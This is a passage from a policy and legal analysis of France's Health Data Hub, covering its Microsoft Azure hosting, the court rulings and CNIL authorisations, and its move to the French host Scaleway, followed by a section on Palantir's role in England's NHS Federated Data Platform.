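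There were eighteen petitioners this time, including InterHop, an association that promotes shared, open algorithms in hospitals; the CNLL, which represents free-software companies; Nexedi; two doctors' unions, the Syndicat de la médecine générale and the Union française pour une médecine libre; the national journalists' union; an association of people with haemophilia; and Constances, which speaks for volunteers in France's largest health cohort. The petitioners argued that Microsoft remained subject to American surveillance law whatever it promised in a contract, so the Hub was exposing patients to the access that the Court of Justice had just condemned.

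They also had other reasons, according to the petitioners' statement published by InterHop. The general practitioners worried about medical secrecy and the journalists about their sources. Didier Sicard, a professor of medicine, objected that France would enrich Microsoft for nothing and shut French companies out of the analysis. Bernard Fallery, a professor of information systems, criticised the centralisation of the data. A move to a French host would satisfy Sicard and Nexedi but would do little to address Fallery's criticism. In 2021, the member introducing InterHop to an Assemblée nationale committee described its aim as decentralised hosting under local control, which a change of host alone would not achieve.

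The petitioners used an emergency procedure in which a judge can protect a fundamental freedom within days. The judge may act only against a serious and manifestly illegal infringement, and the measures must normally be temporary. The procedure suited a pandemic, but its test was hard to meet for people complaining about something that had not yet happened.

The CNIL largely supported the applicants. It told the court that Microsoft might still be able to read the data despite encryption, and that an American demand for the data would be unlawful under Article 48 of the GDPR. It preferred a host outside the reach of American law, but suggested that a European company could instead run Microsoft's software under licence without giving Microsoft access to the records. The CNIL did not ask for an immediate stop, because it thought the Hub needed a transition period.

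The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 13 octobre 2020* (2020) distinguishes transfers that the Hub might agree to from disclosures that the United States might compel. Transfers by agreement caused little difficulty. The servers were in the Netherlands and due to move to France, and Microsoft had agreed in September not to process the data elsewhere without the Hub's approval. On 9 October, the day after the hearing, the minister banned any transfer of the data outside the EU. Microsoft only had a use for technical monitoring and billing data abroad.

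To assess the risk of compelled disclosure, the judge applied the Schrems II test to a processor inside Europe, examining both the contract and the foreign law that binds the company. The contract allowed Microsoft to disclose data if the law required it. The judge read "the law" as European or national law only, and ordered the parties to write that into the contract within fifteen days. But Microsoft's technical measures did not prevent all access by the company itself. The judge therefore could not entirely rule out that Microsoft would comply with a Section 702 demand, which would violate the GDPR.

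The petitioners had won the point they cared about most, yet the judge refused to suspend the processing, for four reasons:

- The Court of Justice had ruled on transfers to the United States. It had not ruled on American companies' subsidiaries that process data within Europe.
- The petitioners had shown a risk that someone might break the law in future, not an actual breach, and Cnam pseudonymised the records before the Hub received them.
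- Research on Covid served an important public interest, and the Hub's Azure platform had no equivalent at the time.
- Measures that would remove the risk altogether, such as a change of host, went beyond what an emergency judge can order.

The judge attached conditions to the third reason. The Hub could use the platform for a Covid project only if doing so was proportionate to the health risk, the project was urgent and no satisfactory technical alternative was available in time. The CNIL was to check these conditions whenever it authorised a project.

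The judge refused the request but found that US government access to French health data could not be ruled out, so both sides could claim something. InterHop overstated this finding when it announced that the court had recognised that the US government could access the data "without control". Its description of the refusal as a decision for the very short term was more accurate. The judge had noted the French government's stated wish to remove the risk as soon as possible, and expected the Hub to keep looking for better safeguards in the meantime.

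### A promise without a deadline anyone could enforce

On 19 November 2020 the health minister told the CNIL's president that he shared her aim of having a new technical solution in less than two years. In January 2022 the Hub withdrew its application to the CNIL to host the main SNDS database. In February 2023, after the two years had passed, a later health minister wrote to the CNIL that no alternative to Microsoft existed yet, and proposed that the Hub request authorisation for one use of the data at a time.

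That retreat has probably protected patients more than any clause in the Microsoft contract. American authorities cannot compel Microsoft to hand over records it does not hold, and in April 2026 the full copy of the SNDS was still with Cnam, whose staff had to extract the data for each project. Researchers waited longer for data as a result. Vilboeuf called the delays "excessive" and listed the choice of Azure among the causes, along with the regulations and the pandemic.

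Two French companies, Clever Cloud and Cleyrop, asked the Conseil d'État to annul what they took to be the minister's decision to abandon the promised two-year deadline for changing the host. They also asked it to order the state to find another solution within six months or pay 5,000 euros for each day of delay. The Conseil d'État (2025) rejected the case, no. 495606, on 25 June 2025. It held that the minister's letter of February 2023 did not abandon the change of host. In the letter, the minister had only answered a request for information and proposed a temporary arrangement, so there was no decision to annul.

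The result is awkward because the companies could have challenged a minister who openly dropped the promise, but not one who missed the deadline while still professing to want the change. They might have done better to ask the minister formally to act, since a refusal, even a silent one, normally counts as a decision under French law. The judges did not rule on whether hosting the data with Microsoft was lawful.

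### EMC2, the warehouse the CNIL accepted reluctantly

EMC2, an example of the one-at-a-time approach, is a data warehouse that the Hub undertook to build after winning part of a tender from the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU. Its purposes, according to the CNIL's *Délibération 2023-146 du 21 décembre 2023* (2024), include studying how safe medicines are in everyday use and designing and validating tools that help doctors diagnose patients. It covers patients who have stayed since 2022 in four hospitals or hospital groups in Lyon, Nancy and Paris. The hospitals supply these patients' records from 2018 onwards, and Cnam supplies claims from 2015 onwards for the patients, a control group and some patients' children.

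Hospitals remove names before sending records to the warehouse, and Cnam gives each patient a code that exists only there, so nobody can use it to link the records to other SNDS extracts. Only anonymous results may leave the warehouse. But it holds each patient's sex, month and year of birth, date of death and commune of residence, and the Hub may keep the records for twenty years.

The CNIL considered the security measures proportionate but objected to the host. It accepted that the risk of disclosure to a foreign power is usually tolerable, especially where the European Commission has found the country's data protection adequate. But for the most sensitive databases it recommends a provider subject only to European law, and it had always asked for one when a project linked a health data warehouse to the SNDS. Until EMC2, every applicant had agreed. The CNIL also noted that the prime minister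 had told public authorities in May 2023 to keep particularly sensitive data out of reach of foreign law.

Three public bodies, including the health ministry's digital department, which Ghariani led before she joined the Hub, then looked for an alternative. They reported on 13 December 2023 that no provider could meet the Hub's requirements in time, and that a separate platform for EMC2 might delay the Hub's departure from Azure. Eight days later the CNIL authorised the warehouse for three years, the period in which the Hub was supposed to leave Azure. The CNIL regretted that the state had not used its health data strategy to encourage European providers to develop suitable services, and suggested that EMC2 could have served as a trial for the future platform.

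The three-year authorisation ends on 21 December 2026, counted from the decision. The CNIL does not appear to have published a renewal by early December. The Hub has chosen a French host, Scaleway. Ghariani expected the first part of the new infrastructure only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and planned to keep Azure running for twelve to eighteen months in the meantime. The Hub will need a new authorisation to keep EMC2 on Azure, and it will be harder this time to argue that no other provider exists.

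### The DARWIN EU ruling of March 2026

On 13 February 2025, the CNIL authorised another three-year project for the medicines agency, as part of DARWIN EU. The agency uses this network to get answers from health databases across Europe without collecting the records. The French studies estimate how many people have particular diseases or take particular medicines. They do not involve training models, but researchers who train models on the Hub's platform rely on the same host.

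The European Medicines Agency is the controller, the Hub is its processor, and Microsoft hosts the data for the Hub. According to the agency's *Notice d'information collective relative à la protection des données personnelles* (2025), people working at the Hub or on its behalf analyse the records, and the agency's staff have no access to them. The extract includes each patient's sex, month and year of birth, département of residence, long-term illnesses, and the medicines, examinations and hospital care they received, with dates.

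Two groups asked the Conseil d'État to annul the authorisation. One consisted of the association Les Licornes célestes and two individuals, with support from Clever Cloud, Cleyrop, Nexedi, the CNLL and others. The other consisted of InterHop, Constances, the Syndicat de la médecine générale, a health workers' union and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights organisation. Unlike the petitioners of 2020, both groups used the ordinary procedure, so the judges could examine the merits in full. The court ruled on both cases, nos. 503159 and 504171, on 20 March 2026.

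The petitioners argued that the adequacy decision behind the Data Privacy Framework was invalid and wanted the Court of Justice to examine it. According to the Conseil d'État's *Décision du 20 mars 2026* (2026), that argument could not affect the outcome. The CNIL had authorised processing only in data centres in France, with no transfer of health data, so its authorisation did not depend on the adequacy decision. For the same reason, the authorisation did not breach the French public health code, which forbids transfers of SNDS data outside the EU.

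This follows from the definition of a transfer. But the petitioners mainly feared a disclosure that nobody in Europe would authorise, and leaving such a disclosure out of an authorisation does not prevent it.

**Technical data under standard clauses.** Microsoft administrators in the United States may receive technical data about the connections of the platform's users, who are researchers and staff. This data includes no health data. The judges held that standard contractual clauses gave appropriate protection. They did not make the check of American law that Schrems II requires for such clauses, although exporters can pass that check more easily while the Commission's finding on American law stands.

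**American access to the health data.** The judges then turned to the main question, whether Microsoft offered the "sufficient guarantees" that Article 28 of the GDPR requires of a processor. They acknowledged that the possibility of American authorities requesting the data through the parent company "cannot be entirely excluded" (translated). They also recognised that the records were particularly sensitive because they were health data and had scientific and economic potential.

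The judges weighed this against the safeguards. Cnam and the Hub control the pseudonymisation. The Hub limits how long it keeps the raw data, checks the risk of re-identification at each export and analyses logs of user activity. Microsoft cannot obtain SecNumCloud qualification, but it holds the HDS certificate and undergoes the regular audits it requires. The authorisation also lasts only three years. The judges found that, given all these circumstances, the CNIL had not misjudged the matter or breached the GDPR.

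The petitioners also relied on a French law of 2024 with stricter rules on cloud hosting. The judges ruled that the relevant article could not yet be used against the authorisation because the government had not issued the decree it required.

### Can these safeguards hold against a foreign state?

A contract binds only the parties to it. Microsoft Ireland can promise to follow the Hub's instructions, but an American court would address its order to the parent company, and an agreement with a French public body would not release the parent from it. Microsoft France's legal director had told the Senate that he could not rule this out. Technical measures protect the data better than a contract only if Microsoft cannot undo them.

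Most of the safeguards in the ruling protect against dangers other than an American court order to Microsoft. The export checks would catch a researcher who tried to take patient records out of a workspace, but Microsoft could copy a disk without going through an export. The Hub's logs show what users do on the platform, but would not necessarily show what Microsoft does on the underlying infrastructure. The HDS audits check whether Microsoft runs its data centres securely, which helps protect against criminals but does not affect its duty to obey an American judge.

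The list does not include encryption. In 2020 the judge found that encryption did not entirely prevent Microsoft from accessing the data. Three days before the 2026 ruling, Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Vilboeuf whether the data stayed encrypted during processing. He did not know and offered to reply in writing. He said the Hub could refuse Microsoft's engineers access to the data, but that feature applies to the company's normal maintenance, not to court orders.

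Pseudonymisation and the limits on storage are more useful here because they reduce what Microsoft could hand over. They protect DARWIN EU's patients better than EMC2's. The DARWIN EU extract gives a patient's département, which typically has hundreds of thousands of inhabitants, while EMC2 gives the commune, which may have only a few hundred. Even so, the DARWIN EU data include dates of treatment, which can identify a patient. The time limit on storage is not entirely clear, because the medicines agency counts its three years from the start of each study. It could therefore seek to keep data from a study that began late after the authorisation had ended.

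Chatelain warned that a large, well-organised health database is valuable for training algorithms even if nobody can identify any patient in it, so pseudonymisation cannot reduce this danger. The judges also mentioned this economic potential, but it seems a weak reason to fear American orders in particular. Criminal warrants and Section 702 serve investigations and foreign intelligence, and neither gives an American company a way to acquire French training data. A company could more realistically use the data commercially through the Hub's normal approval procedure, whatever the host's nationality.

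The defence of the ruling rests on proportionality. The GDPR requires sufficient guarantees and security appropriate to the risk, given the likelihood and severity of harm and the cost of preventing it. It does not require certainty. If the mere possibility of a foreign order disqualified a host, many European companies with business in the United States might fail the test too, and patients would lose studies that could reveal a dangerous side effect. An order for these records seems unlikely, and even if one came, the recipient would get coded data. On that view, the CNIL could reasonably accept a small risk for three years in return for better evidence on medicines.

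I find the proportionality argument persuasive as far as the law goes.

The 2026 ruling is weaker on the alternatives to Azure. In 2020 the judge allowed a project to use Azure only if no satisfactory alternative existed, and in 2023 the CNIL accepted EMC2 only after a search for one had failed. The 2026 judges did not ask whether another host could have done the work. Article 28 does not strictly require them to, since a controller may choose any processor with sufficient guarantees, and French courts normally assess a decision by the circumstances on the day it was taken, here in February 2025. But the risk of using Azure would be easier to justify if no other host could do the work. The judges heard the case on 5 February 2026. Four days later the Hub asked cloud companies for offers, and eight took part.

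The judges also declined to refer the case to the Court of Justice because they saw no reasonable doubt about how to interpret the GDPR. That is in tension with the 2020 order, in which their colleague noted that the Court of Justice had never ruled on American subsidiaries processing data in Europe. The *Latombe* judgment of 2025 did not settle that question. A ruling from the Court of Justice would have bound courts throughout the EU. Without one, a Dutch or German court can still take a stricter view than the French one.

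The choice of host affected continuity of service as well as confidentiality. Vilboeuf told the inquiry that he considered the risk of disclosure very low, and he seemed more worried about what he called the "kill switch", an abrupt end to Microsoft's updates. He said security updates would be among the first to stop, leaving the platform more exposed to ordinary attackers. Pseudonymisation and export checks would not keep the platform running, and he cited this dependence on Microsoft as a reason to press ahead with the move away from Azure.

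## Moving the Health Data Hub from Microsoft to a French host

When Vilboeuf spoke of a "kill switch" in March 2026, French law already required the Hub to protect its records from foreign authorities. Article 31 of the law of 21 May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space (the SREN law) created that duty, but the prime minister did not sign the decree that made it enforceable until 14 April 2026. Nine days later the Hub announced that it would leave Azure for Scaleway, a French cloud company that did not hold the security qualification the decree requires.

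### Article 31 and its late decree

Article 31 binds State administrations, State operators and some public interest groups, a legal form that lets public bodies run a service with other partners. It applies when one of them rents cloud computing from a private company for particularly sensitive data. Data qualify if they are legally protected by secrecy, such as medical secrecy, or the State needs them for its essential tasks, and if a breach could seriously harm, for example, public security, people's health or intellectual property. The cloud service must then protect the data from any access by foreign public authorities unless EU or member state law authorises it.

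The Hub is a public interest group, and parliament applied Article 31 to it directly instead of leaving the choice to the government. Parliament gave the government six months to settle the details by decree, but the government missed the November 2024 deadline. The Conseil d'État then refused to apply Article 31 to the DARWIN EU project because the decree had not been issued. The prime minister signed the decree 25 days after that ruling.

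According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026), the decree took effect on 17 April and extends the duty to six more groups, including the digital health agency and a centre that gives researchers secure access to confidential data. It requires ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, to set requirements in ten areas, among them encryption, incident handling, returning data when a contract ends and protection from foreign authorities. Providers can prove compliance with either an ANSSI qualification or an equivalent European certificate. Boero's *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (2026) reports that a further order by Lecornu in August made version 3.2 of SecNumCloud compulsory.

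Administrations that had already begun a project with a non-compliant provider can ask for an exemption. The minister responsible must give reasons, the prime minister must approve, and the government must publish the decision. As long as France has no acceptable offer, the exemption lasts a year and the administration can apply again. Once one exists, the exemption can run for at most eighteen months.

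The Hub's work on Azure predates the law, so an exemption could cover it. The length of the exemption would depend on when an acceptable offer first became available, which is debatable. The Premier ministre's draft decree, *Projet de décret relatif à la protection des données stratégiques et sensibles*, proposed judging offers on whether they met the administration's functional needs, as well as on price, security, exit terms and independence. Under those criteria, a provider could hold the qualification and still not be acceptable for the Hub.

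The deadline for ending an exemption depends on which offer counts as the first acceptable one. ANSSI qualified S3NS, a Thales group company that runs Google Cloud technology, on 17 December 2025. If that was the first acceptable offer, an exemption would have to end by June 2027. If the first was the public cloud of the French company OVHcloud, which announced its qualification on 1 September 2026 (OVHcloud, 2026), the Hub would have until about the end of February 2028. Ghariani described her plans for Azure to the parliamentary inquiry on 29 April without mentioning an exemption.

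### What SecNumCloud demands beyond HDS certification

Microsoft already held an HDS certificate, and the Hub's records were in French data centres. Article 31 demands more because American authorities could still order the company to hand over data. Microsoft's representative, Carniaux, told a Senate inquiry into public procurement in June 2025 that he could not rule out such orders for French citizens' data. The question concerned data that public bodies entrust to Microsoft through UGAP, the State's central purchasing agency. He said that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded and tries to refer the authorities to the customer, but that it has to comply with a valid order. Microsoft also told the senators that it now keeps European customers' data in Europe, but this does not protect the data from such an order.

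The testimony added little to the law, since the emergency judge had reached much the same conclusion in 2020, but it mattered politically. A National Assembly report on a bill to extend Article 31 to local authorities cites the Senate's inquiries as evidence that public bodies needed stricter rules. A Senate report from the 2025–2026 session classifies reliance on foreign cloud providers as a risk to data sovereignty.

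HDS certification and SecNumCloud both cover ordinary security, such as access control and building security. They differ most on who can own the host and which states can give it orders.

| Point | HDS certification | SecNumCloud 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Any commercial host of health data | Private clouds that hold the State's particularly sensitive data |
| Storage | European Economic Area | European Union |
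| Foreign law | The host documents its safeguards and discloses its exposure | The host must be able to resist foreign orders |
| Ownership | No limit on foreign owners | Limits on non-European capital and voting rights |
| Access by staff outside Europe | Possible with safeguards | Support and operations teams work in the EU |
| Hosts in April 2026 | 302 | About nine |

ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) limits companies based outside the EU to 24% each of a provider's capital or voting rights, and 39% together. A wholly owned Microsoft subsidiary therefore cannot qualify, however well it runs its data centres. Independent auditors check close to 300 requirements, ANSSI decides whether to grant the qualification, and it lasts three years. The provider's contracts must also include a clause that lets customers recover all their data, according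 to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

The small number of qualified hosts explains why the government has not imposed SecNumCloud on everyone who handles health data. Latombe pointed to Doctolib, the appointment-booking company, which holds very large amounts of health data with HDS certification alone. Under the latest HDS rules, hosts must state in their contracts whether non-European law applies to them, and the digital health agency is to publish the answers. Ghariani agreed that transparency about foreign law was not enough. But with 302 HDS-certified hosts and only about nine SecNumCloud-qualified ones, she thought the government could not merge the two lists at once without harming the industry. She could not say how many of the 302 were subject to non-European law. The next revision of the HDS rules is due around 2027, after long negotiations over an EU-wide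 cloud certificate.

Chatelain suggested an intermediate level, with lighter rules on physical security than SecNumCloud but the same protection from foreign law. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, had already recommended in October 2025 that HDS certification adopt SecNumCloud's requirements on foreign law. Whether these proposals are adopted matters a great deal to hospitals. Article 31 generally does not cover public hospitals, because they are not State operators, so a hospital can still build its own data warehouse with an American company's certified subsidiary. The Cour issued a further report on these warehouses on 26 November 2026. They hold the test results and doctors' notes that the SNDS lacks, which makes them at least as sensitive.

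ANSSI grants the SecNumCloud qualification to specific services rather than whole companies, so it is useful to an AI project only if it covers the graphics processors on which the model trains. The customer remains responsible for its own passwords, access rights and configuration. The qualification also does not require European software. S3NS depends on Google's code, and addresses this by running the service itself and inspecting the source code, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. This should keep the records out of reach of orders from American authorities, but S3NS would still be in difficulty if Google stopped supplying updates.

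### Eight bids, none of them complete

The Hub chose a provider through "Nuage public", a catalogue of cloud services that UGAP negotiates for public bodies, rather than through a separate tender open to any company. It sent the providers a list of more than 350 technical requirements. Eight companies made offers, and the Hub's team spent over 28 hours questioning them between February and April. Specialists from the research institute Inria, the State's digital department and the health ministry helped assess the answers.

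None of the eight met every requirement. In a hearing record published by the Assemblée nationale, Ghariani told the inquiry that the assessors had nonetheless agreed that workarounds with the chosen company could replace the missing functions without unreasonable losses of time or security. She singled out managed Kubernetes among the functions that had appeared since 2023. Kubernetes is open-source software that distributes programs across many machines, and the Hub relies on it to give each research team a separate workspace that can grow when a project needs more computing power.

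On 23 April the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), or Health Data Hub, announced that it had chosen Scaleway, part of the telecoms group iliad, as its new host. Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest. In its press release the Hub said it chose Scaleway for security, capacity to grow and resilience, and acknowledged that the two partners still had to build some of the security options the platform needs. Scaleway agreed to lend two experts for the development work, and the Hub plans to do without an outside integrator such as Capgemini.

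Trade secrecy covers some details of the bids, so Ghariani offered to send them in writing, and the public does not know which of the 350 requirements Scaleway failed or what the workarounds are. A missing billing function would be harmless, but weaker separation between projects' workspaces would matter to patients, because it stops a researcher, or an intruder with the researcher's stolen password, from reaching other projects' records. It is somewhat reassuring that Inria and the State's own engineers were involved, though they judged a planned system and not a working one.

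### Scaleway's missing qualification

In its press release, the Hub described Scaleway as a sovereign cloud and did not mention SecNumCloud. Scaleway had earlier passed the first milestone of SecNumCloud qualification, at which ANSSI agrees to begin the process, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. In late October 2026, Scaleway's website still listed the qualification as "not yet granted", and the company does not appear to have announced it since. Both Scaleway and Microsoft hold HDS certification.

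Le Monde Informatique's *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé* (2026) reports that Free Pro, another iliad company and the group's business subsidiary, obtained the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification on 1 December after more than two years of work. The qualification covers Free Pro's private cloud, Dedicated Secure Cloud, which the Hub did not choose. It does not extend to Scaleway's service.

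Using a French host protects the data considerably even without the certificate, because Scaleway has no American parent that a court could order to produce files. The company maintains that its customers' data stay entirely under European jurisdiction. But the CLOUD Act can also reach European companies with enough business in the United States, and an HDS audit does not test Scaleway's claim. ANSSI's auditors would examine the company's shareholders, its subcontractors and whether anyone outside the EU could get into its systems. Until they finish, patients have only Scaleway's assurance, which is probably sound but does not satisfy Article 31.

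The gap also creates a legal difficulty. The decree allows exemptions for projects that had already begun when Article 31 took effect. The Hub can argue that its platform is one continuous project, begun in 2019, that is only changing host. An opponent could reply that parliament allowed exemptions to give administrations time to leave non-compliant providers, not to let them sign up with new ones. That objection would be strongest if the Hub loaded the whole SNDS onto Scaleway before the qualification arrives, since nothing of that size is on Azure today. The opponents lost in March because there was no decree, and they could now cite one.

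The Hub could avoid the problem by waiting or by moving to a provider that is already qualified, but either choice would prolong its stay on Azure. For most patients whose records are already there, moving to an unqualified French host would probably carry less risk of a foreign order than another year with a Microsoft subsidiary. Waiting adds no such risk for the many more people whose records the Hub has yet to load, because the copy does not yet exist.

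### Two platforms at once

The Hub says it planned from the start to be able to change host, which it calls "reversibility", with a first study in November 2019. The platform uses widely available cloud standards, so its engineers do not have to rewrite everything. The move is still slow because more than 250 projects run on Azure, and the Hub will not stop them before the new infrastructure can take them. Ghariani plans to keep Azure for twelve to eighteen months but did not specify when that period would begin. The Hub would stop using Azure between April and October 2027 if the period is counted from the hearing, or between late 2027 and the middle of 2028, possibly after an exemption had run out, if it is counted from the opening of the new infrastructure at the turn of the year.

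Ghariani told the inquiry that the migration would cost nothing extra, because the Hub's own developers would do most of it, and that the additional cost would come from running both platforms at once. That cost is probably modest. Azure's bills since 2019 average around 1.5 million euros a year before tax, so the overlap might cost about two million at that rate, and more if usage has grown. She expected the two hosts' prices to be similar afterwards, although negotiations over reserved capacity had barely begun.

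A less visible effect of the move is that developers rebuilding workspaces on Scaleway have less time to load databases. By March 2026, the Hub had loaded fewer than half of the databases in its planned catalogue.

In return, the Hub expects to get its own copy of the main SNDS database. Its staff now write the code that selects the patients and variables for a project and send it to Cnam, which runs the extraction and returns the result. With a copy, they could run the extraction themselves on their own platform. Projects would still need an opinion from CESREES and an authorisation from the CNIL, so the copy would shorten only the stage after approval.

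The Hub aimed to have the copy in place between the end of 2026 and early 2027. It first had to commission a security audit, including an attempt by specialists to break into the Scaleway infrastructure, and obtain the CNIL's authorisation. Latombe added that the government would have to issue another decree at the end of the process. As of early December, the Hub does not appear to have announced that the copy was in place, and given the wait for Decree 2026-272, early 2027 looks optimistic.

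### Could the Hub have started with a European host?

In its October 2025 report on the sovereignty of the State's civilian computer systems, the Cour des comptes found that choosing a non-sovereign host had slowed the Hub's development. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that the CNIL declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full SNDS because of the reach of American law, so researchers kept waiting for Cnam's extractions. The choice of host was meant to get the platform running quickly, but it delayed the full transfer, which would have made the platform most useful.

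The Hub's defenders reply that no European offer was ready in 2019. If they are right, the Microsoft-hosted Hub should be compared with a platform that opened late or was less secure, not with a French platform that worked from the first day. The 2026 selection partly supports their claim, since all eight bidders still fell short after seven more years of development, and Ghariani identified functions that had appeared only since 2023. The Hub also opened in time for Covid research, which a slower start might have prevented.

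But the same selection weakens the defence, because the Hub accepted an incomplete offer in 2026, with workarounds. Nobody has published a comparable test showing that workarounds would have been impossible in 2019 or 2020. Microsoft had a ready product, and the French providers had no comparable public customer to build one for. The Hub expects its demands to improve the services that French companies can offer, so some of the missing functions might have existed sooner if it had brought those demands to a European company in 2020.

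On balance, the Cour's finding about the delay seems right, though it does not show that a French host would have been faster in the first two years. The case against the State is stronger after November 2020, when the health minister had promised to leave Microsoft within two years. By then the Hub had a working platform, a known legal problem and time to pay a European company to close the gaps. Instead, the government studied the market several times, and the full copy is still not available.

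### What the move changes for patients

The move reduces the risk of access by a foreign state, but by less than the publicity about a sovereign cloud suggests. Microsoft never held the complete SNDS, so the move only puts the extracts for some 250 projects and the linked databases in the Hub's catalogue out of its reach. Even that data remains exposed until the Hub closes its Azure platform and Microsoft erases its copies, including backups. The GDPR requires a processor to delete or return the data at the end of a contract. The Hub would do well to destroy its encryption keys too, so that any forgotten backup is unreadable.

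The risk of criminals stealing data probably rises while both platforms are running. Each platform needs its own administrators and an up-to-date configuration, large amounts of data must move between them, and some of the new platform's security functions are provisional. Ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a storage folder open, become more likely when a team is building one system while maintaining another. The planned break-in test directly addresses this risk, and Ghariani has promised crisis exercises in 2027.

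The Hub will keep its copy of the SNDS after the overlap ends. Today, an attacker would have to break into Cnam to steal the whole population's reimbursement history. The Hub's copy will create a second target, on a platform that hundreds of researchers use through workspaces next to the copy. French hosting does not reduce this risk, which depends on how well the Hub separates the copy from the workspaces and how quickly it detects an intrusion.

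The move does little to change the risks of misuse and re-identification. CESREES and the CNIL will review projects as before, and researchers will receive the same coded data. If the copy speeds up access, more people will work with the records each year, which calls for more checks on logs and exports. Ghariani has suggested synthetic data, which the Hub is working on and which would be a better remedy than a change of host. These artificial records reproduce the patterns in a population without corresponding to any real patient. They could be used to test software, but a model that looks for rare cancers would still need real cases, because artificial records may miss or distort the unusual patterns it must learn.

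The Hub will still depend on one supplier after it replaces Microsoft with Scaleway. Its bargaining position should improve, though, because Scaleway uses open standards and other French companies now offer similar services. That advantage would shrink if Scaleway built special security functions for the Hub that no competitor could reproduce. The Hub says it will share its requirements with the rest of the industry, which should help if other providers choose to meet them.

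**Loss of service.** A political decision in Washington could no longer shut down the platform by cutting off Azure, which was Vilboeuf's main worry. Other causes of failure, such as a fire or a major attack, remain, and a smaller company may have fewer spare data centres and engineers to deal with them. During the overlap, the old platform could serve as a partial backup if the new one failed. After Azure closes, the Hub will again depend on one host unless it arranges a second, and neither the press release nor Ghariani's evidence describes such an arrangement.

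The move could help patients most by reducing harm from badly trained models, if the copy of the SNDS arrives. A team training a model to predict complications after surgery could select patients from the whole country, check how many come from poor communes or small hospitals, and revise the selection without waiting for Cnam to run the code again. Repeating these checks faster makes it easier to discover that a group is missing before a model reaches the clinic, but it does not fill the gaps in the SNDS itself.

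This benefit comes more from the CNIL's willingness to authorise a copy with a European host than from any property of Scaleway's servers. A larger team at Cnam could have shortened the same queue without creating a second copy that thieves could attack, but researchers would have had less room to explore the data themselves.

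## Palantir and the NHS Federated Data Platform

Moving the Health Data Hub to a French host will still leave it dependent on one supplier, and the debate in England is mainly about that kind of dependence. NHS England, which runs the public health service, keeps the records in British data centres, but its critics object to Palantir, whose software organises them. Palantir is an American data analytics company that also works for the US military and immigration authorities, and it leads the group of firms behind the NHS Federated Data Platform.

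### What the platform does

A hospital typically keeps its waiting list in one system and its operating theatre timetable in another. If a patient cancels an operation, a scheduler may have to search both, and often a spreadsheet too, to find another patient who is ready for surgery. The platform connects to these systems and converts their records into a common format, so the scheduler can find a replacement on one screen. Hospitals also use it to plan discharges and track cancer patients through their tests, and NHS England has used it to run vaccination programmes.

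The word "federated" describes the platform's structure. According to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, each hospital trust has its own version of the platform, called an instance. So does each integrated care board, the body that plans and pays for care in an area, and NHS England runs a national instance. This differs from federated learning, in which hospitals train one model together without pooling their records. Powell calls the platform an overlay that avoids a single central database, but the platform also stores personal data itself.

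Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer of the health department and NHS England, told the Health and Social Care Committee in June that the platform was "mainly an operational data system" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Sir Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the same hearing that he would want much stronger rules before anyone treated it as a trusted research environment, the British term for a secure processing environment. A company that wants to train a cancer model on NHS records would therefore normally look elsewhere. The platform could still matter to medical AI later because it converts hospital data into one format, which is among the slowest steps in preparing them for training.

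According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir may not sell or market NHS data, even if anonymised, or use it to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. The ban covers only the supplier, so an NHS body could still train a model on the records in its own instance of the platform if it had a legal basis.

Palantir can also learn from the work without keeping patient records. Shadbolt expected it to have gained valuable knowledge of how hospitals organise their work and what questions their staff ask of the data. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP who has studied the contract, told the committee that this knowledge belongs entirely to Palantir. This does not reduce patients' privacy, but it gives the company an advantage over rival bidders.

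### Who controls the records and who can see them

British data protection law uses the same roles as the GDPR. Each trust or care board is the controller of its own instance, NHS England is the controller of the national one, and Palantir is a processor that acts on their instructions. Preet Kaur Gill, the health innovation minister until later in the year, relied heavily on this division of roles when she told MPs that what matters is who controls the data, not who owns the company.

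The contract also keeps storage and processing in the UK and bars the supplier's staff and contractors abroad from accessing personal data. NHS England concludes that the data remain under UK jurisdiction, but, as in the French cases, a contract cannot guarantee this. The CLOUD Act applies less clearly to Palantir than to Microsoft, because it covers companies that offer communications, storage or computing services to the public, and Palantir could argue that it does not. British critics have worried more about what Palantir's engineers can see during normal operation.

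The dispute over engineers concerns the National Data Integration Tenant, an area that records pass through on their way from a hospital's instance to the national one. NHS England removes names and NHS numbers from the data it uses nationally, but Wrigley told the committee that the records pass through this area in readable, identifiable form. The *Financial Times* reported in the spring that NHS England had stopped requiring engineers to get permission for each project and had given them administrative access instead.

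In a written answer of 1 June, which Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) reproduces, Gill defended the arrangement. She said that a small number of authorised supplier staff need such access to maintain the system, including at night, that they may not use the data for their own purposes, and that the system logs everything they do.

But NHS England's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of processing data and the safeguards against them, mentioned only NHS staff. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on patient confidentiality, raised concerns. On 16 June Gill told the committee she was "very sorry" about the error. Later in the hearing she called it a mistake in the wording and a clarification of who has access, as McDonald (2026) reports in *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir*.

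Gill was right that the correction did not change who could see the data. The problem is that Palantir staff already had this access while the official assessment left them out. Ayub Bhayat, who is responsible for the platform at NHS England, pointed out that the website had described the access correctly since January 2024. Few patients read either one, but regulators and hospital data protection officers rely on the assessment.

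Bhayat also told MPs that external contractors must renew their access every three months and that a separate team within NHS England audits the logs. Such logs should catch an engineer who looks up a neighbour, but only afterwards. Wrigley objected that NHS England was auditing itself. In the April debate a Conservative MP, Sir Julian Smith, suggested giving the National Data Guardian more powers or creating an oversight body for the contract. His proposal deserves more attention than it has had, because it would protect patients whoever supplied the software. A British company's engineers would need the same access to keep the system running.

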